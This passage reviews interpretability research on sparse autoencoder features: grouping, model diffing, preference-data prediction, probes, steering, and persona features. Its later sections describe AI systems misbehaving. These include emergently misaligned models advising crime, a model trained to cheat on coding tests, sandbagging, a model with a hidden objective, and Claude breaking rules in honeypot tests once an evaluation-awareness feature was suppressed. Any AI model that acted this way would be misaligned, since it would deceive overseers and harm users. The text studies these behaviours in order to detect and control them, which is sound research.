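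Grouping seems to help in this test, and the researchers' removal of uninteresting features doesn't fully explain the benefit. Single features passed more often after the same filtering but still did worse than groups, and groups did about as well without filtering. One likely reason grouping helps is that a group's description covers more of the words a judge might see.

The summariser did worst with the judges, but the developers rated it highest. Several of its hypotheses concern whole games, such as a fall in early eliminations. A player's path to elimination is rarely visible in 250 tokens. The judges' test therefore favours behaviours that are visible in a sentence or two, and SAE features tend to detect the same kind of behaviour.

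Among the hypotheses from feature groups, the one about dividing the map into "my territory" and "your domain" helped the volunteers most, raising their accuracy by 52 percentage points. The one about using foreign languages did the most harm, lowering their accuracy by 28 points, although it had raised the language models' accuracy by 34. The researchers explain that several of the volunteers' excerpt pairs contained no foreign languages. Across all 18 hypotheses, the largest drop was 48 points, for the summariser's hypothesis that the model struggled less with its tools.

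Much of this variation could be chance. The volunteers gave 277 answers, probably about eight per hypothesis with the hypothesis shown. If someone guesses eight times, their accuracy has a standard error of about 18 points, and only three of the 18 effects are more than twice that large. All the effects also use the same baseline of 48%, so a hypothesis tested on unusually easy excerpts would look helpful. The study shows that a description which looks good to experts and language models may not help other people, but it can't reliably rank the individual descriptions.

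### Duplicate messages

One feature that rose in the successful run responded to duplicate messages, which was unsurprising because the model earned points for each message. While looking into it, Yan and colleagues noticed that the model had also started to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no points. A feature for duplicate diary entries rose together with the one for duplicate messages, and a search for repeated text confirmed both trends.

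In the abstract of the conference version, Yan and colleagues describe this as rewarded behaviour that generalised to similar but unrewarded actions. That is plausible, but the model may instead have become more repetitive in general for some other reason. Training it without the message reward would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the features led the researchers to a change they hadn't been looking for, and they could confirm it without the SAE.

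A single feature was also useful for comparing the two runs. The runs earned similar rewards until batch 9, but a classifier using 20 features could distinguish them fairly well from batch 6. Most of the signal came from a feature for correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game. The model learned to use this tool correctly only in the successful run. With only two runs, we can't tell whether such features would give early warning of other failures, but this one pointed to a specific problem that a developer could fix.

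### A prompt based on the hypotheses

Yan and colleagues also tested whether their hypotheses could improve play. They prompted an untrained Qwen model to imitate ten behaviours, such as building coalitions and issuing ultimatums. Its average score rose by about 14%, from 38.20 to 43.65 (t = 2.91, p = 0.006).

These figures don't fit the number of games. The reported spreads are 2.24 without the advice and 8.06 with it. If these are standard deviations and each condition had n games, then

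t = (43.65 − 38.20) / √[(8.06² + 2.24²) / n]

This gives t = 2.91 for 20 games per condition, but the paper describes ten, for which t is only about 2.06. The p-value would then be slightly above 0.05, so the improvement would just miss the usual threshold for significance. The researchers may have run 40 games in total rather than 20.

Even a clear improvement would provide little evidence for the feature groups. The paper attributes all ten behaviours to them, but two, a focus on attacking Germany and calculated risk-taking, match hypotheses from the summariser. The prompt also includes three passages of play for each behaviour, and some don't fit their headings. For instance, a public message to all players appears as an example of private reflection in the diary. The model could have learned from the passages alone. A fairer test would compare the full prompt with one that contains the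 same 30 passages without the descriptions.

### Comparing features with language-model summaries

A summariser sometimes does better than it did with the Diplomacy judges. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. In one method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped similar differences and had each group summarised. The other method was adapted from the SAE method that Jiang and colleagues used to compare Grok-4 with other models.

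The researchers then tested the hypotheses on answers to 500 new prompts, and the two methods were about equally accurate. Jiang and colleagues had found larger differences with SAE features than with their language-model baselines, so the choice of baseline evidently matters. Kempf and colleagues had also improved their baseline. They gave their judge whole answers, which are better for testing hypotheses about general behaviour than 250-token excerpts from a long game.

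The methods differed more in what they described. One comparison involved a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The language model's description was that the fine-tuned model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. An SAE hypothesis bundled this behaviour with some of the most common words in English. According to that hypothesis, the fine-tuned model used more connecting words, such as "as", "or", "and" and "to", in sentences that encourage harmful actions.

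A feature that represents harmful advice may fire on a harmless word such as "and" because of the text before it. Someone describing the feature could easily mistake that word for the pattern the feature detects. Checking whether the feature also fires on "and" in a recipe would reveal the mistake.

In another comparison, between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the newer version used tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%. The language model's description was that the newer version used tables to organise information, while the SAE method's description was that it used more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table in Markdown. The SAE description is accurate but would be less useful to most readers.

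Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned Qwen model wrote much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Neither method detected that a fine-tuned Gemma model assumed its user was female, because this almost never showed in its answers. Kempf and colleagues suggest using SAE features to find specific words and formatting, and language models to find more general behaviours. The two could be combined similarly for the Diplomacy games, using features to locate passages that changed and then having a language model read those passages instead of only the feature descriptions.

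### Predicting what preference data will teach

The groups in the Diplomacy study describe a model after training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead tried to predict what a model would learn from preference data, in which each prompt has a chosen answer and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

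They used Dolci, a public dataset with about 260,000 pairs of answers. They first fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model on ordinary examples of good answers, and then trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on its activations. These features therefore belong to the model under study, unlike the Gemma features in the Diplomacy study. The main analysis has five steps:

1. Measure how strongly each pair of features is related, based on the texts on which they fire. Link the most strongly related 1% of pairs and divide the resulting network into groups. This gave 814 groups of at least four features.
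2. Sort the preference pairs into 512 clusters, according to which feature groups are active in either answer.
3. Score each feature in each preference pair. It gets +1 if it fires on more than 1% of tokens in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one, −1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Average these scores over the feature group.
4. Compare the group's average score inside a cluster with its average in the rest of the data.
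5. Repeat the comparison on two halves of the data, and keep the result only if both halves agree on its direction.

Suppose a group has four features, for apologies, warnings, statements such as "I can't help" and suggestions of safer alternatives. In a preference pair about a dangerous request, the rejected answer apologises, warns the user and refuses, so it activates the first three features. The chosen answer gives a warning but then complies, so it activates only the warning feature. The scores are −1, 0, −1 and 0, with an average of −0.5. If the average is −0.30 over all pairs in the cluster and −0.05 elsewhere, the difference is −0.25. The prediction is that DPO will make the model refuse dangerous requests less often. (In practice, the tool by default shows only groups of at least ten features.)

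Step 2 treats the chosen and rejected answers alike, so pairs that favour refusal and pairs that favour compliance can end up in the same cluster if they cover the same subject. Step 4 then shows which kind of answer the data favours overall. If the clusters were based on the difference between the two answers, each would contain pairs that favour the same kind of answer, and step 4 would only show this again. Subtracting the average for the rest of the data removes differences that apply everywhere, such as those caused by chosen answers being longer.

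A second version of the analysis starts with the prompts, grouping features that occur together in them. It also groups features whose activity changes together between rejected and chosen answers. It can therefore distinguish data that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests from data that teaches it to refuse harmless ones.

### Good predictions and untested descriptions

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model with DPO and measured how each feature group's activity changed between its answers before and after training. The predictions from the main analysis explained 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9), while those from the version that starts from prompts explained 58%. Many of that version's prompt clusters contained only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 preference pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

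These results compare one set of feature activities with another. A language model wrote English descriptions of the clusters, but the researchers used them only to browse the results, so shuffling the descriptions at random would not change either fit. The fits are evidence that the features track what the model learns from the data, but not that the descriptions are correct. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the fits don't show whether the changes carry over to other kinds of prompt.

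Testing a description requires measuring the behaviour itself, which Bhalla and colleagues did for a few cases. Their main analysis indicated that training on Dolci would teach the model to comply with unsafe requests. After DPO, the model did refuse fewer harmful requests on standard safety tests, and refusals fell in three other models too.

However, the models also refused fewer harmless requests, so it might be more accurate to say that the data teaches a model to refuse less in general. The difference matters because refusing fewer harmless requests is an improvement. A feature group for refusal could support either description, so researchers need to test models on both harmful and harmless requests.

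The analysis that starts from prompts suggested four more specific changes, and the researchers found that all four behaviours increased after DPO:

- flattering users who propose speculative theories in physics;
- writing fan fiction with questionable content;
- recognising which test a question comes from;
- adding links, almost all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics.

On general tests of sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), the model already scored high before DPO, and its score changed only slightly afterward. Without the restriction to physics, the description would have greatly overstated what this training taught the model. These checks cover only a few striking examples, so we don't know how often the other descriptions are right.

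### Removing unwanted formatting

DPO on Dolci also made the model use more bold text, em dashes, emojis, horizontal rules and tables. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent this by targeting one kind of formatting at a time during training. One of their methods changes the reward:

r′ = r − λs

where r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted formatting, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Another method removes the relevant tokens from the training data. These two methods worked best overall, and usually brought formatting back towards its earlier level with little loss of accuracy on other tasks. The researchers could measure this reliably because a simple text search can find bold text or an emoji.

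Targeting one kind of formatting often reduced the others too. Probes trained to detect bold text, for example, seemed to respond to heavily formatted text in general. Acting on a single SAE feature affected other kinds of formatting less, but it also removed less of the targeted kind. The researchers suggest that feature splitting explains the weaker removal. If one feature detects bold text in Markdown and another detects it in LaTeX, acting on only the Markdown feature leaves bold text in LaTeX in place.

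Correcting with a group that contains all the features for bold text might remove more of it. But a group based on co-firing could also include features for tables and headings, which tend to appear in the same answers as bold text, so the correction would affect those too. The experiment didn't test this, because it used formatting features and probes that the researchers had already identified, not the 814 groups.

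The more specific behaviours were harder to prevent. The best method reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. When the researchers removed the questionable fan fiction from the DPO data, the behaviour still increased. They found many more examples in the data from an earlier training stage, so other creative writing in the DPO data may have strengthened something the model had already learned. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that methods like theirs need to account for how behaviours are related instead of treating each as independent.

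### Which features end up together

Grouping by co-firing can produce the same kind of bundle as a single feature. The measure that Bhalla and colleagues used is normalised mutual information, which is 0 if two features fire independently and 1 if knowing whether one fired always reveals whether the other did. For features g and h, it is

M(g, h) / √[H(g) H(h)]

where M is their mutual information and H measures how unpredictable each feature's firing is.

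Suppose reasoning traces make up 10% of a text collection. One feature detects the word "wait" and fires on 60% of the traces and 1% of other texts. Another detects the checking of a step and fires on 60% of the traces and never on other texts. Within the traces, the two features fire independently. Their normalised mutual information across the collection is still 0.28, because both fire mostly on reasoning traces.

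Now suppose the SAE has split checking into two features, one for arithmetic and one for logic. Each fires on 30% of the traces, but never on the same one. Their normalised mutual information is only 0.007. It rises to 0.11 if they instead fire independently within the traces, so that some traces activate both. In either case, "wait" is more closely related to checking than the two checking features are to each other. A method that links only the strongest pairs could therefore join "wait" with checking and leave the two checking features separate.

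Grouping by description would probably put the two checking features together, because both descriptions would mention checking. It might keep the "wait" detector out, but only if the detector's description is accurate. If the description is "step-by-step reasoning", the detector could easily end up in the same group. Ronge and colleagues' features for coffee show how misleading similar descriptions can be.

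| | Grouping by description | Grouping by co-firing |
|---|---|---|
| Joins | features with similar labels | features that are active in the same texts |
| Can undo splitting | yes, if the labels are accurate | only if the parts often occur together |
| Can create a bundle | when different patterns have similar labels | when different patterns share a topic, genre or format |
| Tends to miss | related features with wrong or very specific labels | parts of a concept that rarely occur together |

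Research on other material suggests that features that fire together often share a topic. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) links features that are active in the same sentences of a textbook. The resulting map matches the book's chapters, and even the subchapters on the respiratory system. Grouping by topic is useful for organising knowledge but can be a problem for describing behaviour. If most of the reasoning in the data is mathematical, a group of mathematics features will look like a group of reasoning features.

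Features that rarely fire together can also belong in the same group, for example if they cover different parts of a curved concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* therefore looks for pairs that fire together either unusually often or unusually rarely. In artificial data, this recovered groups of features that matched the known curves. The paper also reports that similarity between decoder directions isn't always enough to find such groups.

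### Checking a group

A simple way to check the groups is to form them again with a different method. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) found four groups of co-firing features in a driving model, and a second clustering method put 94.3% of the features in the same groups. The groups also matched the intended route and the car's speed, though neither was used to form them. Agreement between clustering methods rules out some artifacts of a single method, but both methods would still group "wait" with checking if the two usually occur together. A match with a known variable, such as speed, is stronger evidence.

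For behaviour in text, researchers can test each feature in the group separately on matched passages that separate reasoning from the word "wait". If some features respond to the word and others to the reasoning, researchers should divide the group, because its average activity would hide this difference. They should also plot each feature's activity over training, as Yan and colleagues did for the Napoleon group, because one very active feature can raise the average while the others stay flat.

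It also helps to form groups on one collection of text and test them on another where the suspected patterns occur separately. Random groups of the same size, whose features fire about as often, can serve as a baseline. If they predict training changes equally well, the choice of features adds little. Researchers should also test the description on its own, in a way that a false one could fail. They can give it to people who can't see the feature activity and ask them to mark the behaviour in random early and late passages, or in random chosen and rejected answers.

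Even a well-chosen group of features may not measure how much a text's meaning has changed. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) made controlled changes to the meaning of texts and compared the sets of features that were active before and after. How much these sets changed didn't match how much the meaning had changed by human standards. A large rise in a group's activity during training could therefore accompany a small change in behaviour, so researchers also need to count how often the behaviour occurs.

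## Using features to detect and steer behaviour

A feature can be useful even if its description is imperfect. Researchers want to know whether it detects or changes a behaviour better than simpler tools do. For detection, the main alternative is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. For steering, researchers can instead write a prompt, fine-tune the model, or add a direction computed as the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts.

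Detection uses a feature's encoder and steering uses its decoder direction, so a feature can work well for one and be useless for the other.

### Detection on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE features on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or telling basketball players from other athletes. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the activation at the last token. Each SAE classifier was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines used the activation directly and ranged from logistic regression to small neural networks.

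With many SAEs to choose from, one will often beat the baselines by luck. To avoid this problem, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who chooses whichever available method scores best on validation data. They then measured whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved AUC on test data. With ample training data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these classifiers slightly lowered the average test AUC.

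They had expected features to help more in difficult conditions, because a classifier built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. The results didn't bear this out:

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
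| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped at random | No better than logistic regression |
| New kinds of text | Eight tasks, some with translated texts or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

An earlier Anthropic study of one dataset found a slight advantage for features when it used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which features beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information from several tokens. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46 datasets, although the paper describes a sample of 60. The differences therefore come from only a few datasets, but they still show how much a favourable result can depend on a weak baseline.

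Features did help the researchers find flaws in datasets. In one collection of human and AI-written texts, one feature separated the human texts from the AI texts with an AUC of 0.82, although it mostly fires on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Another feature fires on ungrammatical sentences. Where it didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, the researchers suspected labelling errors. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels.

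But the researchers could also find both problems with logistic regression, by looking at the text it scored highest or the text where its predictions differed from the labels. The feature descriptions were also sometimes unreliable. One feature recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Detecting harmful requests

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a single task in more depth, recognising when a user wants to do harm. They trained classifiers on harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, two public datasets. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks and put harmful text inside innocent requests, such as a request to count the words in that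 text.

The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples, from other collections, contained jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the training set. The researchers expected a classifier based on a few features to perform better on this new data than a linear probe, which can pick up many small accidental differences.

A linear probe generalised to new data better than classifiers built on SAE features. The probe, on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, had an AUC of 1.0 on data like its training set and about 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training set well. Classifiers with about 20 features fit it and worked on similar examples, but were clearly worse than the probe on the new data. Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

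Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions had an AUC only 0.002 lower on familiar data but 0.048 lower on the new data. A probe with an AUC of 0.999 ranks a harmless request above a harmful one in about 1 of every 1,000 pairs. Lowering the AUC by 0.048 raises that to about 49 of every 1,000.

These scores may understate how useful the features were. An early version of the classifier relied on a feature for question marks, which led Smith and colleagues to notice that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this difference and several others before the main comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from what they had learned from the SAE. They still decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

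### Was bundling the cause?

Bundling could easily produce this kind of failure on new data. The bundled feature from the earlier example, which fires on "wait" and also on 30% of reasoning texts, had an AUC of 0.785 on the original data. Suppose someone applies it to a model that never writes "wait" when it reasons, and the texts without reasoning are messages from a delivery company, 60% of which ask the customer to "wait". The feature then fires on 30% of the reasoning texts and 60% of the others, so its AUC drops to 0.35, which is worse than guessing. A feature that fires on the same 30% of reasoning texts and on nothing else would keep its AUC of 0.65.

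A linear probe can also mistake the word "wait" for reasoning if the word predicts reasoning in its training data. Researchers can correct the probe by adding training texts that contain "wait" without reasoning. But more data won't fix a classifier that uses only the bundled feature, because the feature's value doesn't indicate which pattern activated it.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested a related explanation, that their classifiers relied on irrelevant features. For three of the tasks with new kinds of text, they had a language model describe the eight main features and a second model rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than performance had dropped between the original and the new texts. On the third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, they concluded that the classifier needed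 all eight features.

One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, and it didn't fire on the French phrase. This feature depends on wording, so it covers too little of the concept rather than bundling unrelated patterns. Removing other features from the classifier can't fix that.

Smith and colleagues offer four possible explanations for their result. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE might represent the relevant concepts badly, it might lack some of them, or it might represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. They suspect a mixture. Bundling would be one way to represent a concept badly, but neither study compares bundled features with clean ones. A study could do this by taking features that perform equally well on the training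 data, measuring how strongly each responds to cue words alone, and checking whether performance on new data drops most for the features with the strongest responses.

### Steering and the choice of feature

To steer with a feature, researchers add its decoder direction d to the model's activation h, usually at every token:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α pushes the model towards whatever the direction represents, and a negative α pushes it away. If α is too small, the output doesn't visibly change, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense.

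*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features were not competitive at this task or at detecting concepts, where a simple difference between average activations did well.

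The benchmark chose SAE features by their descriptions, which mostly reflect the text that activates each feature. But steering depends on what a feature makes the model write, which can be quite different. When Arad and colleagues later discarded features with little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold, making SAEs competitive with methods that need labelled examples. This is a sensible way to choose features for steering, but it requires testing each one first, because a feature's description doesn't reliably predict what it will do.

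Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They used labelled data to choose features and write new descriptions for them. The features then came close to matching LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights, on the benchmark. However, a researcher who has labelled examples can also fine-tune the model or compute a direction from them, so this result makes SAEs a reasonable alternative but doesn't show that they are better.

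Steering with more features doesn't reliably work better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tried several ways of ranking features and steered with increasing numbers of them. No ranking gave steady improvement. Beyond some point, features with little effect or the wrong effect outweighed the useful ones.

### Features without a fixed effect

Even a feature that a task depends on may not push the output in a consistent direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* distinguishes two roles. A concept-like, or "value-like", feature carries the same information in every context, such as a city's country. A function-like, or "pointer-like", feature supports an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, so the result depends on which word is copied.

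The researchers removed one feature at a time from an SAE's reconstruction in Gemma 2 2B and recorded how the logits of all possible next tokens changed. They repeated this in many contexts. To measure consistency, let v₁ to vₙ be the changes in n contexts, each scaled to length 1. Their average cosine similarity is

C = (‖v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ‖² − n) / (n(n − 1))

C is 1 if the change is identical every time and 0 if all the changes are at right angles to each other. A feature that helps the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another tends to have a low C, because it makes a different word more likely each time.

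For the function-like group, the researchers chose features that were active on nearly all examples of four tasks, such as copying a sequence or applying an invented rule. In one task, the model had to find the label that the prompt assigned to certain words. Removing nine of these features together reduced its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine random features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. But of the 239 features across all tasks and SAEs, only three had effects that followed one stable direction.

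Concept-like features had more orderly effects, though rarely simple ones. The researchers studied features involved in recalling which country a city is in. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of the features with enough data had effects confined to a few dimensions. Only 25 of 10,632 had effects along a single direction. Amplifying a feature for France might therefore favour the word "France" in one sentence and something related to French in another.

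These results come from one layer of one small model and cover only the next token. A feature could consistently produce a behaviour that takes several sentences even if its effect on the next token varies. For example, a feature that makes a model check its arithmetic would make "7" more likely in one problem and "12" more likely in another, so C would be low even though the model did the same thing in both. To test features for such behaviours, researchers need to read what the steered model writes.

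### Persona features and emergent misalignment

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is the strongest case for using features in this way. Betley and colleagues had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health and law. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

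To find out what had changed inside the model, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They narrowed these down in four steps:

1. They ran the original model and nine misaligned ones on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen and kept the top 1,000.
2. They amplified each of these in the original model at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that most increased misaligned answers.
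3. For each of the 40, they tried 15 strengths and used the highest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They kept the ten features that then had the strongest effect, and found that suppressing these could make the misaligned models behave better.

The researchers described the features only after this selection, using the texts that activated each one most and the words its decoder direction promoted. The most powerful feature activates on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a role without rules. Its decoder direction promotes words such as "killing" and "executions". When they amplified this feature, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

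Several tests support this description. The feature's peak activity distinguished jailbreaks with a persona from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. Amplifying the feature also made GPT-4o better at predicting all the bad-advice datasets and worse at predicting almost all the good-advice ones, which suggests why training on bad advice would strengthen it. Its effect was fairly specific, since it increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did increase errors.

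The label "persona" is less certain than the feature's effect. Jailbreaks that assign a role usually describe someone cruel or lawless, so the feature could respond to hostile language as well as to a character. Testing it on harmless roles, such as a cheerful pirate, and on hostile text without a character would help separate these patterns.

The feature could also give early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, its activity rose noticeably at 5% bad data, but misaligned answers didn't appear until 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, although that model scored zero on the main misalignment test.

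Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy case because they already knew about the misbehaviour, they had prompts that brought it out, and the training was short and narrow enough for the relevant change to stand out. The first step, ranking the features, doesn't strictly need those prompts. The toxic persona feature and the three main sarcasm features were still in the top 100 when they ranked features on the fine-tuning data instead. But they needed a measure of misalignment to pick out the features that cause it.

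They report that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods did, but they don't compare the two formally. Soligo and colleagues compared average activations on aligned and misaligned answers, without using an SAE, and found a direction that controls misalignment. So the SAE's main advantage here was probably that it broke the change into parts that people could read about and test separately.

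### What later work on persona features found

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis in four open models. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, to exclude changes that any medical or legal training would cause. More than half of the 200 features that rose or fell most still had descriptions unrelated to alignment, such as conversation structure or single tokens. They hand-picked 126 features whose descriptions suggested themes such as manipulation, mockery and refusal, and amplified them one at a time.

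| Model | Candidates | Caused misalignment | Highest rate from one feature | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The rise in a feature's activity didn't predict how much misalignment it caused when amplified, but its description was of some help. In three of the models, candidates chosen by description caused misaligned answers 2.2% to 4.6% of the time on average, each at its best strength, compared with at most 0.2% for random features from the same lists of 200. This is good evidence that descriptions can help identify features worth testing, even though about 80% of the candidates failed. The comparison slightly favours the candidates, because Vetter and colleagues tried extra strengths for promising ones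 and prioritised features that appeared in several fields.

The researchers also searched a million web pages for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains, domination and abuse. Fine-tuning on these pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, even when they were reformatted as answers to prompts. Fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers inspired by the same pages caused misalignment at rates of up to 10.8%. Similar material based on random pages had a weaker effect. Both topic and form therefore matter, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the machine-written style.

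*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines a related problem, which is that directions for a persona often also contain its style. It extracts a small set of directions before any misaligned fine-tuning, compares them with random ones, and includes a test designed to separate persona from style. The toxic persona feature may also combine the two, since a villain's values and way of speaking usually appear together.

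### Features in Anthropic's system cards

Developers publish system cards to describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) uses features to investigate whether the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests. According to the summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became more active during training. The activation of another feature, labelled "Fake or suspicious content", rose on honeypot prompts, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave.

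When the researchers suppressed this feature, Sonnet behaved unethically more often. In one simulated competition, the normal model refused to train on user data marked "do not use". With the feature suppressed, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. In another, the normal model stopped running a mine after noticing that the role looked like a test. The altered model kept up production after learning that waste from the mine was poisoning villages.

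The feature's label allows more than one interpretation of these results. Suppressing the feature might make the model less aware of being tested, or less suspicious of wrongdoing in general. In the competition, the normal model's stated reasons were privacy, the law and the warning on the data. These reasons fit the second interpretation as well as the first.

Anthropic's researchers took ten answers to each of 100 honeypot prompts and found that the natural activity of four such features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. They also caution that recognising a test might remind the model of its principles, without any strategic deception. Even with these features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models.

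Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview continues this kind of analysis. According to an outside summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, the researchers found causally important features by estimating how much small changes in each one would affect the output. These features have labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". This method avoids relying on the most active features, but a feature with a large effect can still be mislabelled.

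### Why successful steering doesn't prove a description

Suppose researchers amplify a feature labelled "checks its work", and the model checks more steps. The feature may represent checking, or it may only promote the word "wait", which then prompts the model to check.

Two experiments could distinguish these explanations. In the first, researchers amplify the feature while preventing the model from writing "wait" or similar phrases. If the model still checks more, the feature does more than promote the word. In the second, they leave the feature alone and insert "wait" where the steered model would have written it. If this produces as much checking, the word is enough to explain the effect. The tests with reworded passages are still needed to show when the feature normally fires.

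Steering can also change a score by disturbing the model in general. *Can SAE Steering Reveal Sandbagging* tried to restore the performance of a model that had been told to do badly. Contrary to expectations, features labelled for optimal performance or accuracy had no significant effect at any strength. Some features related to evaluations or deliberate underperformance did better than unrelated ones, but the researchers warn that steering with them might just add more targeted noise.

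### Discovering concepts or acting on them

In their position paper, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. This explains much of the evidence. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so someone has to know what to look for. When those labels exist, they usually produce a better detector than an SAE trained without them. But an SAE can also provide a list of candidate concepts that nobody had thought to label, such as question marks in DeepMind's work.

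In a blind test described in Anthropic's *Auditing Hidden Objectives*, four teams investigated a model that colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal. Some teams used SAEs to identify the problem and trace it to the training data. Despite their negative results, Smith and colleagues still think SAEs could be useful for investigating unexplained failures.

One objection is that simpler tools can make discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same dataset flaws with logistic regression, and Kempf and colleagues found that a language model could describe differences between two models about as accurately as an SAE. Another objection is that discovery and action overlap. Researchers discovered the toxic persona feature and then found that it was effective for steering, and better selection has made SAE features more competitive on AxBench. The limits may also apply only to current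 SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the team behind the 113-dataset comparison, says that some future form of SAE might be useful for monitoring and control.

Bundling may do more harm when researchers use features to discover behaviour than when they use them to steer it. A researcher who steers with a bundled feature can measure the result and use the feature if it works, but one who is trying to learn what a model is doing has only the feature's description to rely on. If the description is "reasons more" and the model only writes "wait" more often, the discovery is false. The successful discoveries avoided this problem because researchers could confirm them without the feature, by counting question marks or looking at how texts ended. For behaviours that are harder to count, researchers could use the feature to find candidate passages, have people label them, balance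 the cue words across the labels, and train a linear probe on the result.
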